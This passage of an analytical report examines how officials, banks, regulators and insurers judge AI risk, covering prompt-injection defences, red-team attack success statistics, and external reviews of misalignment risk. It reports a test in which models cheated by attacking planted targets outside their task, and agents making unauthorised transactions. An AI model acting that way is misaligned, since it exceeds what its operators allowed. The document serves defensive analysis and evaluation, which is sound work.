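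Carroll expects AI to make this worse, because judging a model's training data takes very different skills from completing an authorization file. In Carroll's hypothetical case, an assessor has one to two weeks to review an AI-enabled drone swarm and asks for evidence that the engineers can't produce because of how the model works. The two sides then spend weeks rewriting documents.

Superiors may also blame officials for approving a system that attackers later break into, but until recently nobody held officials accountable for delay. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for approval. Congress tried to correct this imbalance for the military in its fiscal year 2026 defence law, which sets deadlines and makes officials justify delays in writing.

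Carroll found no official figures on how long authorization takes and relies on practitioners' accounts. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months. The accounts and the survey are good evidence of how authorization goes wrong, but not of how often it does. They are also much more about delay than about whether authorized systems suffer fewer successful attacks.

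Critics also complain that an approval assesses the system at a single moment but can last up to three years, while the software may change every week. To address this, Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, introduced continuous authorization in 2018. The official approves the pipeline of tests and checks that every change must pass, and developers can then release any update that passes. The military formalised the idea in 2024. To qualify, a team must monitor its controls continuously, defend the system actively and follow modern development practices.

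Continuous authorization helps teams that already have an approval and good automation, but it does little for a first application. Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll reports that agencies rarely achieve it.

The agency's pipeline tests the agency's own changes to the benefits assistant, but the most important change may come from the supplier, which can replace the model without going through that pipeline. Carroll proposes that AI agents continuously attack each system once it meets a short list of critical controls. That would catch some of the supplier's changes, because the agents would attack whichever model was running that day. Carroll admits that staff might trust the automated results too readily.

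### NIST's unfinished controls for AI

Officials could judge AI systems more easily if they had a list of controls written for AI. NIST is preparing such lists, which it calls overlays. An overlay selects controls from the general catalogue and adapts them to one technology. NIST does not require organisations to use overlays.

The work appears to be behind schedule. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of the first overlay and planned full drafts by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The newest document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was still the January outline. NIST renamed the project in October because an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It hopes to finish the series in 2027.

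That outline covers only predictive AI, such as models that forecast machine failures or screen job applications. NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI and for agents, so an official deciding on the benefits assistant has no finished overlay to use.

At least one suggestion in the outline would not work well for the benefits assistant. NIST proposes checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. This makes sense for a model that takes sensor readings, but the assistant reads letters in ordinary English, where a malicious instruction can look like any other sentence.

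### When the supplier updates the model

Change management is the control for updates. For ordinary software, a team records the approved configuration, works out what each change affects, and tests those parts. In its outline, NIST extends that record to the model, its data and the surrounding software. It warns that minor changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour and recommends scanning for vulnerabilities after every significant change to a model.

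The table applies the same ideas to the benefits assistant, which goes further than NIST has so far.

| Task | Ordinary software update | New model from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Record what was approved | Version numbers and settings | Also the model version, its standing instructions, the files it can search, the tools it can use and its filters |
| Notice the change | Staff install the update or read the release notes | Staff may not know unless the supplier tells them |
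| Work out the effects | Trace which functions use the changed code | Assume that any behaviour may have changed |
| Test | Rerun the tests for those functions | Rerun ordinary tasks and known attacks, several times each |
| Go back if necessary | Reinstall the old version | Possible only while the supplier still offers the old model |

Suppose the new model gives claimants better answers but follows hidden instructions in six of 200 test letters, while the old model followed them in two. Chance could easily produce that difference. The team would need more tests to tell whether the new model is more vulnerable, but the supplier may already have set a date for switching off the old one.

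The agency can deal with some of this in its contract by asking for advance notice of changes and a fixed model version for a set period. The official can also make the authorization lapse whenever the model changes, but someone then has to decide what counts as a change. Carroll points out that military rules already require a new review for "significant" changes without defining "significant" precisely, which tempts teams to release an update and ask forgiveness later.

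### How banks approve statistical models

Banks have long approved systems whose behaviour comes from data, such as models that estimate which borrowers will default. US regulators issued guidance on this, called SR 11-7, in 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued its replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026.

Under the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. The validators examine its assumptions and data and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200, will default, and 290 do. If borrowers default independently, chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the bank should adjust or rebuild the model. The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing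 to force a change. The assessors Carroll describes often lack the expertise to provide it.

A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, if it explains the model's limitations to the people involved and restricts or closely monitors the model's use. A bank that buys a model should still learn how it works and check its results, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

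The guidance isn't binding. The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They wrote it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they excluded generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance can therefore cover a bank's fraud filter but not its customer-service agent. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

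The exclusion leaves a gap, but deleting it wouldn't help much. A bank can compare its predictions about loans with thousands of outcomes, whereas a successful attack on an agent gives it only one, which it may never discover.

### Acceptable risk in European law

Under Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, the residual risk of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The supplier must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, so it can't simply sign off on a flaw that it could feasibly have designed out. It must then add safeguards against the risks it can't remove, and give its customers information and, where appropriate, training.

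The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify whose judgement counts. In practice the supplier will decide first, and a regulator may disagree later. The Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, so the theft of a customer's trade secrets could fall outside the assessment. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rule from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

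The most capable general-purpose models have separate rules, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to follow them. A company that signs the code divides each serious risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, into tiers based mostly on what a model can do, and explains in advance how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to reduce the risk before going ahead, for example by restricting or delaying the model.

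Signatories also have to leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model, the model can improve after the tests, and attackers can get around safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company considers a model dangerous once it scores 60 on a test of hacking skill. If past tests have understated scores by up to 10 points, scores rise by about three points a month, and the next test is three months away, the company should act once the model scores 41 (60 − 10 − 9). The code lets each company decide the size of its margin, so a rival with more faith in its tests could wait until 55.

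### Why developers use capability thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar tiers in their own safety policies before the code existed. Typically, once a model can seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Because this is a capability threshold, nobody has to estimate how many novices will try.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, compare this with a direct limit on risk, such as a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider such limits more principled, because they address the harm itself, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those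 thresholds to make decisions.

That is a reasonable compromise as long as tests can show when a model crosses the threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, so models now score too high for the results to reveal much. Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low", but with less confidence.

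METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, looked at the same evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Two informed parties could disagree about whether the same models had reached a capability threshold, even though such thresholds are meant to be easier to apply than risk estimates.

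### An outside check on Anthropic's judgement

Anthropic's judgement about the risk of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, depends even less on measurement. The *Risk Report* (2026) bases it on a series of claims, including that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely" to exist without Anthropic having noticed it, and that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it did exist.

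Readers can interpret words like these very differently. To use invented percentages, one reader might take "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 70%, which puts the chance of misalignment that Anthropic fails to contain at 1% × 30% = 0.3%. Another might take them as 5% and 55% and get 5% × 45% = 2.25%, more than seven times as much. Anthropic's overall rating was "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

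Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

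The reason for the rating matters more here than the rating. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, Anthropic's acceptance of it will become outdated as the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what they wrote. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. METR got far more access for its November work on AI research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR for part of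 the argument, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators such as METR with the government supervisors inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small, isn't independent, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.

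Gyges is right that an authorizing official can refuse to let a system run, while METR can only publish its opinion. But METR has been critical in those opinions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and METR at the time expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Even a fully independent reviewer would lack a standard to apply. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. A bank's validator can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but METR had to decide whether a long chain of qualitative arguments was persuasive.

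### Removing one of three ingredients

Willison, who had seen the weakness behind EchoLeak in many other products, made the best-known argument for designing the risk out. In June 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the system fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison advises against combining all three. Some vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers that rate a failing grade in security because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

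The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt Injection Is Not SQL Injection (It May Be Worse)* (2025) that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix. It advises developers to limit what a misled model can do, and suggests that a language model may be unsuitable if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The benefits assistant has all three ingredients, and removing any of them has a cost.

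| What the agency removes | What the assistant can still do | What the agency gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Explain the general rules on benefits | Answers about a claimant's own case |
| Untrusted content | Answer questions that staff type in | Automatic handling of letters and emails, which was the main purpose |
| Outside communication | Draft replies for staff to check and send | Immediate replies, and the staff time that checking takes |

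The last option is the most practical here. Suppose the agency sends 300,000 replies a year and staff take two minutes to check each one. The checks would take 10,000 hours a year and cost $400,000 at $40 an hour. If a data theft would cost $4 million and the checks would stop every theft, they pay for themselves when the agency would otherwise expect more than one theft every ten years. If tired staff miss half the thefts, the break-even point rises to one every five years.

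An official who can say only that the frequency is between 0.05 and 0.8 can't be sure which choice is cheaper, but needs only to judge whether the frequency is more likely to be above or below the break-even point. Some restrictions make the decision easy. If stopping the assistant from loading outside links and images costs $20,000 a year and closes the route a thief would use, the agency saves money even if this prevents only one theft in 100 years.

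The agency could also limit one of the ingredients instead of removing it. While reading a letter, the assistant could have access only to that claimant's file. A criminal who writes in under their own name could then extract only their own data. Someone posing as another claimant could still get that person's file, so the agency would need to check identities as it does now.

### Secure design patterns

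*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns for building an agent that can do useful work with untrusted text. The paper's principle is that once an agent has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. The table shows how each pattern might work for the benefits agency.

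| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What the agency gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | It picks from a fixed list, such as "send form" or "pass to staff" | Any reply that isn't on the list |
| Plan then execute | It fixes its steps before it reads the letter | Reacting to surprises, such as news that the claimant has died |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each letter and returns only set fields, such as the type of benefit | Details that don't fit the fields |
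| Dual model | One model reads letters but has no tools, and another uses tools but never sees the text | Simplicity, and choosing tools in light of what the letter contains |
| Code then execute | It writes a short program for the task, which then processes the letter | Tasks that nobody can specify in advance |
| Context minimisation | It turns the letter into a database query, then discards the letter before writing the reply | Replies that respond to the letter's wording |

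These patterns differ in how much they protect. With "plan then execute", a malicious letter can't make the assistant email a stranger, because that step isn't in the plan, but the letter can still influence what the reply says. The action selector is much safer but much less useful. An agency might use it for routine requests and send everything else to staff.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how much one such design reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete. Their system, CaMeL, builds on the dual-model idea. It turns the user's request into a program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would send data somewhere it shouldn't go. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%.

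A loss of seven percentage points is small for that much protection, but the guarantee covers only what the security rules cover. Someone has to write those rules for each organisation, and if the rules are too strict, the system asks for permission so often that users approve requests without reading them. The loss could also be much larger for open-ended work. A programming agent may need a company's private code, public web pages and an internet connection within the same hour, and a developer whose agent is denied one of them may switch to an unapproved tool that has all three.

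Willison's rule also deals only with data theft. An agent that has no private data but can approve payments could still follow a criminal's instructions and pay the wrong person. The benefits assistant could tell a claimant the wrong deadline because of a sentence hidden in a forwarded email, even if it can open only one file and staff send every reply. An official would still have to sign off on these risks.

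The official would, however, be accepting less risk, and on better evidence. An assessor who knows nothing about machine learning can check that the assistant's account can open only one file at a time and that the network blocks its outgoing connections. If the agency enforces both limits outside the model, they also stay in place when the supplier replaces the model.

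## Whether attack tests can be turned into a probability of loss

Limiting what an AI system can reach makes a successful attack less costly. An official still has to judge how often attacks will succeed, though, and an underwriter has to put a number on it. Both need roughly the same calculation:

expected annual loss = attacks per year × attack success rate × chance that safeguards fail × cost per success

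The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make a system do what the attacker wants. Suppose a company's email assistant receives 2,000 malicious emails a year and its model follows the hidden instructions in 2% of them. The filters around the model miss a quarter of those, and each attack that gets through costs $10,000. The expected loss would be 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × $10,000 = $100,000 a year.

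| Link | Where the number comes from | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | The company's own logs, which miss attacks that nobody noticed | Mostly guessed |
| Attack success rate | Red teaming by developers and outside testers | Measured, but only for the attacks they tried |
| Chance that safeguards fail | The same tests with safeguards switched on | Measured for some products |
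| Cost per success | Similar incidents without AI, and limits on what the system can reach | Partly borrowed, partly guessed |

Errors in the links multiply. If each of the four numbers is right to within a factor of three and the errors are independent, the product is right to within a factor of about nine, so the $100,000 could be anything from $11,000 to $900,000. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the product could be off by a factor of 81.

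If the tests ran with the filters on, multiplying by 0.25 would count their effect twice, the same mistake as with the retailer's refund approvals.

### What a clean test shows

If a tester runs 1,000 independent attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate may be zero, but it may also be higher. A system with a true rate of 0.3% would withstand all 1,000 attacks about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound at roughly 0.3%, which can be estimated by dividing three by the number of attacks when none succeeds.

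A rate of 0.3% still allows 300 successful attacks in 100,000 exposures. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 tests without a successful attack.

An exposure here means an attack, not an ordinary use of the system. If one email in 1,000 is malicious, 100,000 emails contain 100 attacks, and at most 0.3 of them would be expected to succeed under the same bound. An insurer who multiplied the attack success rate by the customer's total email traffic would overstate the loss a thousandfold.

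Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The success rate per attempt is therefore of little use to an underwriter who doesn't know how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices.

A clean result also applies only to the kind of test that produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a test in which models were given very hard hacking exercises. The testers planted extra targets outside the assigned task to see whether a model that was stuck would cheat by attacking them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, since the test covered just two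 planted services in an unusual setting. More runs of the same test would lower the bound given by the three-divided-by-*n* rule, but they wouldn't show how Astra behaves in other settings.

### Repeated attempts on the same scenario

Results from real systems don't fit the arithmetic above well, which assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Under those assumptions, an attacker would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and would almost certainly succeed within 200, but the actual figure after 200 was 78.6%.

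The likely reason is that scenarios differ. Imagine 14 scenarios, of which three resist everything and the other 11 each give way 22.6% of the time. The average for one attempt is 17.8%, and after 200 attempts the attacker has broken 11 of 14, or 78.6%. (Anthropic used 14 scenarios in a later version of this test, so the real count may well have been 11.)

In a coding setting, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. An insurer that charged every Opus 4.6 customer the average price would therefore overcharge some and undercharge others, which encourages adverse selection.

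Clustering also weakens the evidence from tests in which no attack succeeds. In a browser test of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic made ten attack attempts in each of 110 environments, and none of the 1,100 succeeded with its strongest safeguards on. Counting every attempt separately gives an upper bound of about 0.27% on the attack success rate. But ten attempts on the same web page aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, and counting each environment once gives a bound of about 2.7%. An underwriter should probably use the higher figure, because a customer's agent will work on pages unlike any of those tested.

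### When the attacker adapts

An attacker who fails can change the attack, but a fixed test set does not account for this. The set also becomes easier to pass as developers train their models against known attacks.

In January 2025, NIST showed how much this matters with a test of agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection that takes over an AI agent. The strongest existing attack it tried succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks raised that to 81%. The models tested are long out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern.

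AI4I (2026), an Italian institute for industrial AI, compared fixed and adaptive jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to produce harmful material it would normally refuse. Fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, and it usually succeeded within the first one or two revisions. Further revisions added few successes, so a cap of ten attempts per user would not have prevented many jailbreaks.

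Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has the most useful comparison for pricing, because only the attacker changed. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, trained an attacking system on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

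| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

For Opus 5 the rate rose 34-fold from 2.68%, an increase of 88 percentage points that sampling error can't explain. With 8,000 independent attempts, the usual margin of error around 2.68% would be about 0.35 percentage points, and even with a generous allowance for clustering it would be far smaller than the increase. Running the older attacker another million times would have narrowed the margin without correcting the estimate.

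The ranking of the models also changed. An insurer who priced by the older test would have charged an Opus 5 customer less than a third as much as a Fable 5.1 customer for this risk. By the newer test, the Opus 5 customer should have paid 60% more than the Fable 5.1 customer. This weakens a common defence of technical pricing, that test scores can at least rank customers correctly even if nobody trusts the absolute numbers.

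Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test and not a realistic threat. Both attackers practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance of being caught. This is a fair point about an agent a company has built for itself, but it is weaker for a mass-market product like Copilot. A criminal can buy a subscription, practise for weeks and then send the finished attack to thousands of companies, each of which sees only one attempt.

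The true rate for a given customer probably lies between the two columns, which for Opus 5 means between 3% and 91%. Anthropic also cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on how stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. This is a problem for underwriters, who set the price before the attacker moves.

### Which model was under attack?

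The Fable 5.1 figures partly reflect a different model's answers, which an insurer could easily miss. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for dangerous hacking requests and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was built to improve on Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Under the stronger attacker, the classifier diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and every successful attack came from those. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

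The rule of three would put Fable 5.1's own rate below about 0.1%. That bound would be too low, because those requests came from only 40 scenarios and the classifier determined which ones reached Fable 5.1. It may have diverted the most aggressive attacks, leaving Fable 5.1 with the weaker ones.

For a customer, though, the 56.87% is the relevant figure, since the customer gets whichever model answers. A change to the classifier could raise or lower it sharply without any change to Fable 5.1. Anthropic also released an upgraded model on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a policy priced on the Fable 5.1 results in October could have been covering a different system a month later.

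### Contests and in-house tests

Public contests test systems against a wider range of attackers than one company's tool does. Gray Swan runs such contests, which it calls arenas. It tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from arenas held in early 2026. The attacks tried to get agents to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

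OpenAI's in-house test shows a larger improvement than the contest. The success rate of indirect prompt injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement, compared with about threefold on the contest attacks. The two measures differ, because one counts single queries and the other counts 15 attempts. The outside result is still preferable, because OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red evaluations in the in-house test. The models are therefore likely to do better on that test than on attacks they haven't trained against.

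Even the contest figure may be too low for a determined attacker, because people wrote those attacks before Astra came out and nobody revised them after seeing Astra refuse. A new contest aimed at Astra would be a harder test. No contest can help estimate the first link in the chain, the chance that someone attacks at all, because contestants are invited to attack.

### How much safeguards help

Insurers like to give a fixed discount for a safeguard, such as 20% off for a filter. The test results suggest that the right discount for a filter depends heavily on the model it protects.

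Anthropic's prompt-injection probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the coding test, they cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by 80%, from 90.93% to 18.21%, but against Sonnet 5 by only 19%. They made no difference for Opus 5 in the computer-use test. Even with the probes, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 coding scenarios. If one success is enough to steal the customer database, the probes would hardly help against an attacker with 200 attempts, but they would help a great deal if the company's security team spotted the attack after five.

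OpenAI's results on ordinary mistakes are similarly uneven. Its testers gave agents office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then counted unintended outcomes. A policy telling the agent when to ask the user for confirmation cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% of tests to 7.4%, a reduction of about four-fifths. The same policy cut Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%, a reduction of just over a third. Astra leaked data slightly more often with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%), probably by chance.

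An insurer that gave both customers an 80% discount for the confirmation policy would undercharge the Astra customer. In practice, the insurer should test the whole system with its safeguards on, instead of treating each safeguard as a separate multiplier. This costs more, because the insurer can't reuse one customer's results for another with a different filter.

### Pricing from an agent's logs

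A different approach is to look at what an agent actually does at work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, by Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), prices each task from its trace, the log of tools the agent used and messages it sent. The same action can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another, so the researchers combine the trace with facts about the customer and the contract. Their formula for the expected claim is

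L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here *p* is the chance of a loss, and *v* is a discount for how well the logs would prove that the agent caused it. The customer keeps a share *ρ* of each loss. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible, *C* is the policy limit, and E means the average over possible losses. In an invented example, a task has a 2% chance of a $60,000 loss, the logs are good but imperfect (*v* = 0.8), the customer keeps 10%, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $100,000. The deductible leaves $50,000 of the loss, so the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $720.

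To get *p*, the method scores every action. The most important input is how hard the action is to undo. Reading a file scores 0, sending an email 0.8, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. The method multiplies this score by a weighted sum of the other inputs, which include how much the action affects and how uncertain the agent seems to be. An agent that only reads therefore can't add to the risk. The method then blends the average score with the scores of the worst actions and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the result into a probability.

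In one of the paper's examples, an agent repairs a program and then updates a live database without a trial run. The estimated chance of failure is about 6% after the first eight steps, rises to nearly 23% with the database update, and ends at 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium, which includes an extra charge for very bad outcomes, is $12,324.

Few customers would pay 42% of the amount at stake. But Xu and colleagues assume that a human review costs a coding customer $80, and the database update is exactly the step a reviewer should look at. The method recommends a review whenever the claims it would avoid are worth more than the review itself. That seems to me its most useful feature for

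 a manager deciding which of an agent's actions need approval, and it doesn't require an insurer at all.

In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, a flat price for every user of the same product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. Under the flat price, low-exposure customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

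The flat price is a weak baseline because the simulated customers have average assets at risk ranging from $2,000 to $250,000, and no competent underwriter would charge them all the same. Some of the improvement over it therefore comes from knowing who the customer is, which an insurer can learn from an application form without any logs.

The larger problem is that the researchers drew a true chance of failure for each task, then generated the scores of the agent's actions by adding a little random noise to it. The pricing method recovered most of the answer from those scores. This shows that the method works if logs contain the information, but not that real logs contain it. The score performed much worse on 5,000 real coding traces. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad run as riskier than a randomly chosen good one) was 0.637, where guessing would give 0.5. A simple model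 based only on which tools the agent had used reached 0.658.

The second result came from 1,000 real coding traces. Reviewing or restricting the riskiest tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100, while interfering with 18.8% of tasks. A less selective rule that applied whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool interfered with 25.7% of tasks, and that average loss was about $5,000.

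The researchers used real traces, but assigned a dollar loss to each one using rules they had written. They also assumed the benefit of a review, setting it as a share of that loss, rather than measuring money saved by stopping a live agent. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which is some reassurance that the rules make sense. But in the reviewed file, only 53.7% of the explanations for a loss were marked "yes", and the rest were marked "partial". Agreement that a deletion is dangerous also doesn't establish that it costs $30,000. Xu and colleagues accept this, and present their results as evidence about which pricing and control methods work better, not as rates an insurer could charge.

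They also find that better pricing alone doesn't keep an insurer solvent. In the simulation, premiums usually failed to cover claims and expenses until the insurer added a heavy loading for extreme losses. The heaviest loading they report raised the solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8% but also drove some buyers away.

A theorem in the paper limits the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and bounded permissions. The number of comparable traces an insurer needs grows with the number of features it has to track, and quadruples whenever the useful differences between customers halve. A general-purpose agent has no natural limit on its features, so its past traces may reveal little about the next task. This is another reason to give agents narrow permissions, which secure design already requires.

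When applied to security, the formula lacks a term for how often somebody attacks the agent, as does the one Trout and colleagues propose. An agent can look safe in a log from a quiet month because no criminal had yet sent it a malicious email.

### Severity scores are not losses

Security teams already rate the severity of flaws such as EchoLeak, but those ratings are a poor guide to the cost of an attack because they describe the flaw, and most of the cost depends on the victim.

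In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, the average read-only customer has $2,000 at risk and the average financial customer has $250,000. The same flaw in the same product would get the same severity score for both, although the financial customer could lose 125 times as much. The score that Xu and colleagues give to actions has the same limitation until they add the customer's details. Without those details, an email confirming a lunch order and an email containing 10,000 salaries would score the same, because neither can be recalled.

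Severity also depends on whose harm counts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. One defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and the other defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people. A leak of medical records might cost a clinic $50,000 and also cause its patients great distress, which that figure doesn't include. An underwriter can reasonably price the $50,000 plus any damages the patients could win. An official signing off on risk for a public service should also consider the harm to patients, even if no court would award them damages.

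A severity score is still useful for sorting test results. Anthropic checked by hand that the successful attacks in its browser test were all in low-severity scenarios, which matters more to an insurer than whether the attack success rate was 2% or 3%. But someone has to attach a cost to each scenario, using the customer's data and payment limits.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Serious losses may come from failures too rare to appear in any affordable test. Methods for extrapolating from test results to such failures work better for accidents than for attacks.

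One method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each piece of text it might produce. From these, a tester can sometimes calculate how likely a harmful answer was even when the model gave a harmless one. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 test prompts has a one in 10 million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. If the highest chance keeps growing tenfold with every tenfold increase in prompts, the tester can estimate from those 1,000 prompts that the most dangerous of a million would have a one in 1,000 chance.

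This assumes that the trend will continue and that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Both assumptions are plausible for a help desk whose customers ask much the same questions every month, but neither holds once an attacker deliberately searches for the worst prompt. The attacker may find in an afternoon a prompt that ordinary users would send once in a billion conversations.

Another method is to replay real work. OpenAI took more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, simulated how Astra would have handled them, and labelled the results for misaligned behaviour. Astra received about 53% fewer of the more serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. Because the tasks came from real use, the rates should be closer to those in everyday use than rates from a test built to provoke failures. A deployer could do the same with its own logs before accepting a new model. However,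 even if a particular disaster never occurred in 54,000 tasks, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, and a large company's agents might complete 18,000 tasks in a morning.

A third option is to break a rare loss into more common steps. If a thief needs the model to obey a hidden instruction, a filter to miss it and the network to allow the data out, a tester can measure each step separately. With invented rates of 10%, 5% and 2%, the product is one in 10,000, and each rate is high enough to measure with a few hundred tests. Engineers must check that the steps fail independently, because an attacker who writes a message to fool both the model and the filter may succeed far more often than 0.5%, the product of the first two rates.

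### Checking test scores against claims

Trout and colleagues want insurers to treat evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data". An insurer could test whether this is justified by recording each customer's score at the start of the policy and later comparing it with claims. Xu and colleagues note that closed claim histories for AI agents don't yet exist, so nobody can make this comparison yet.

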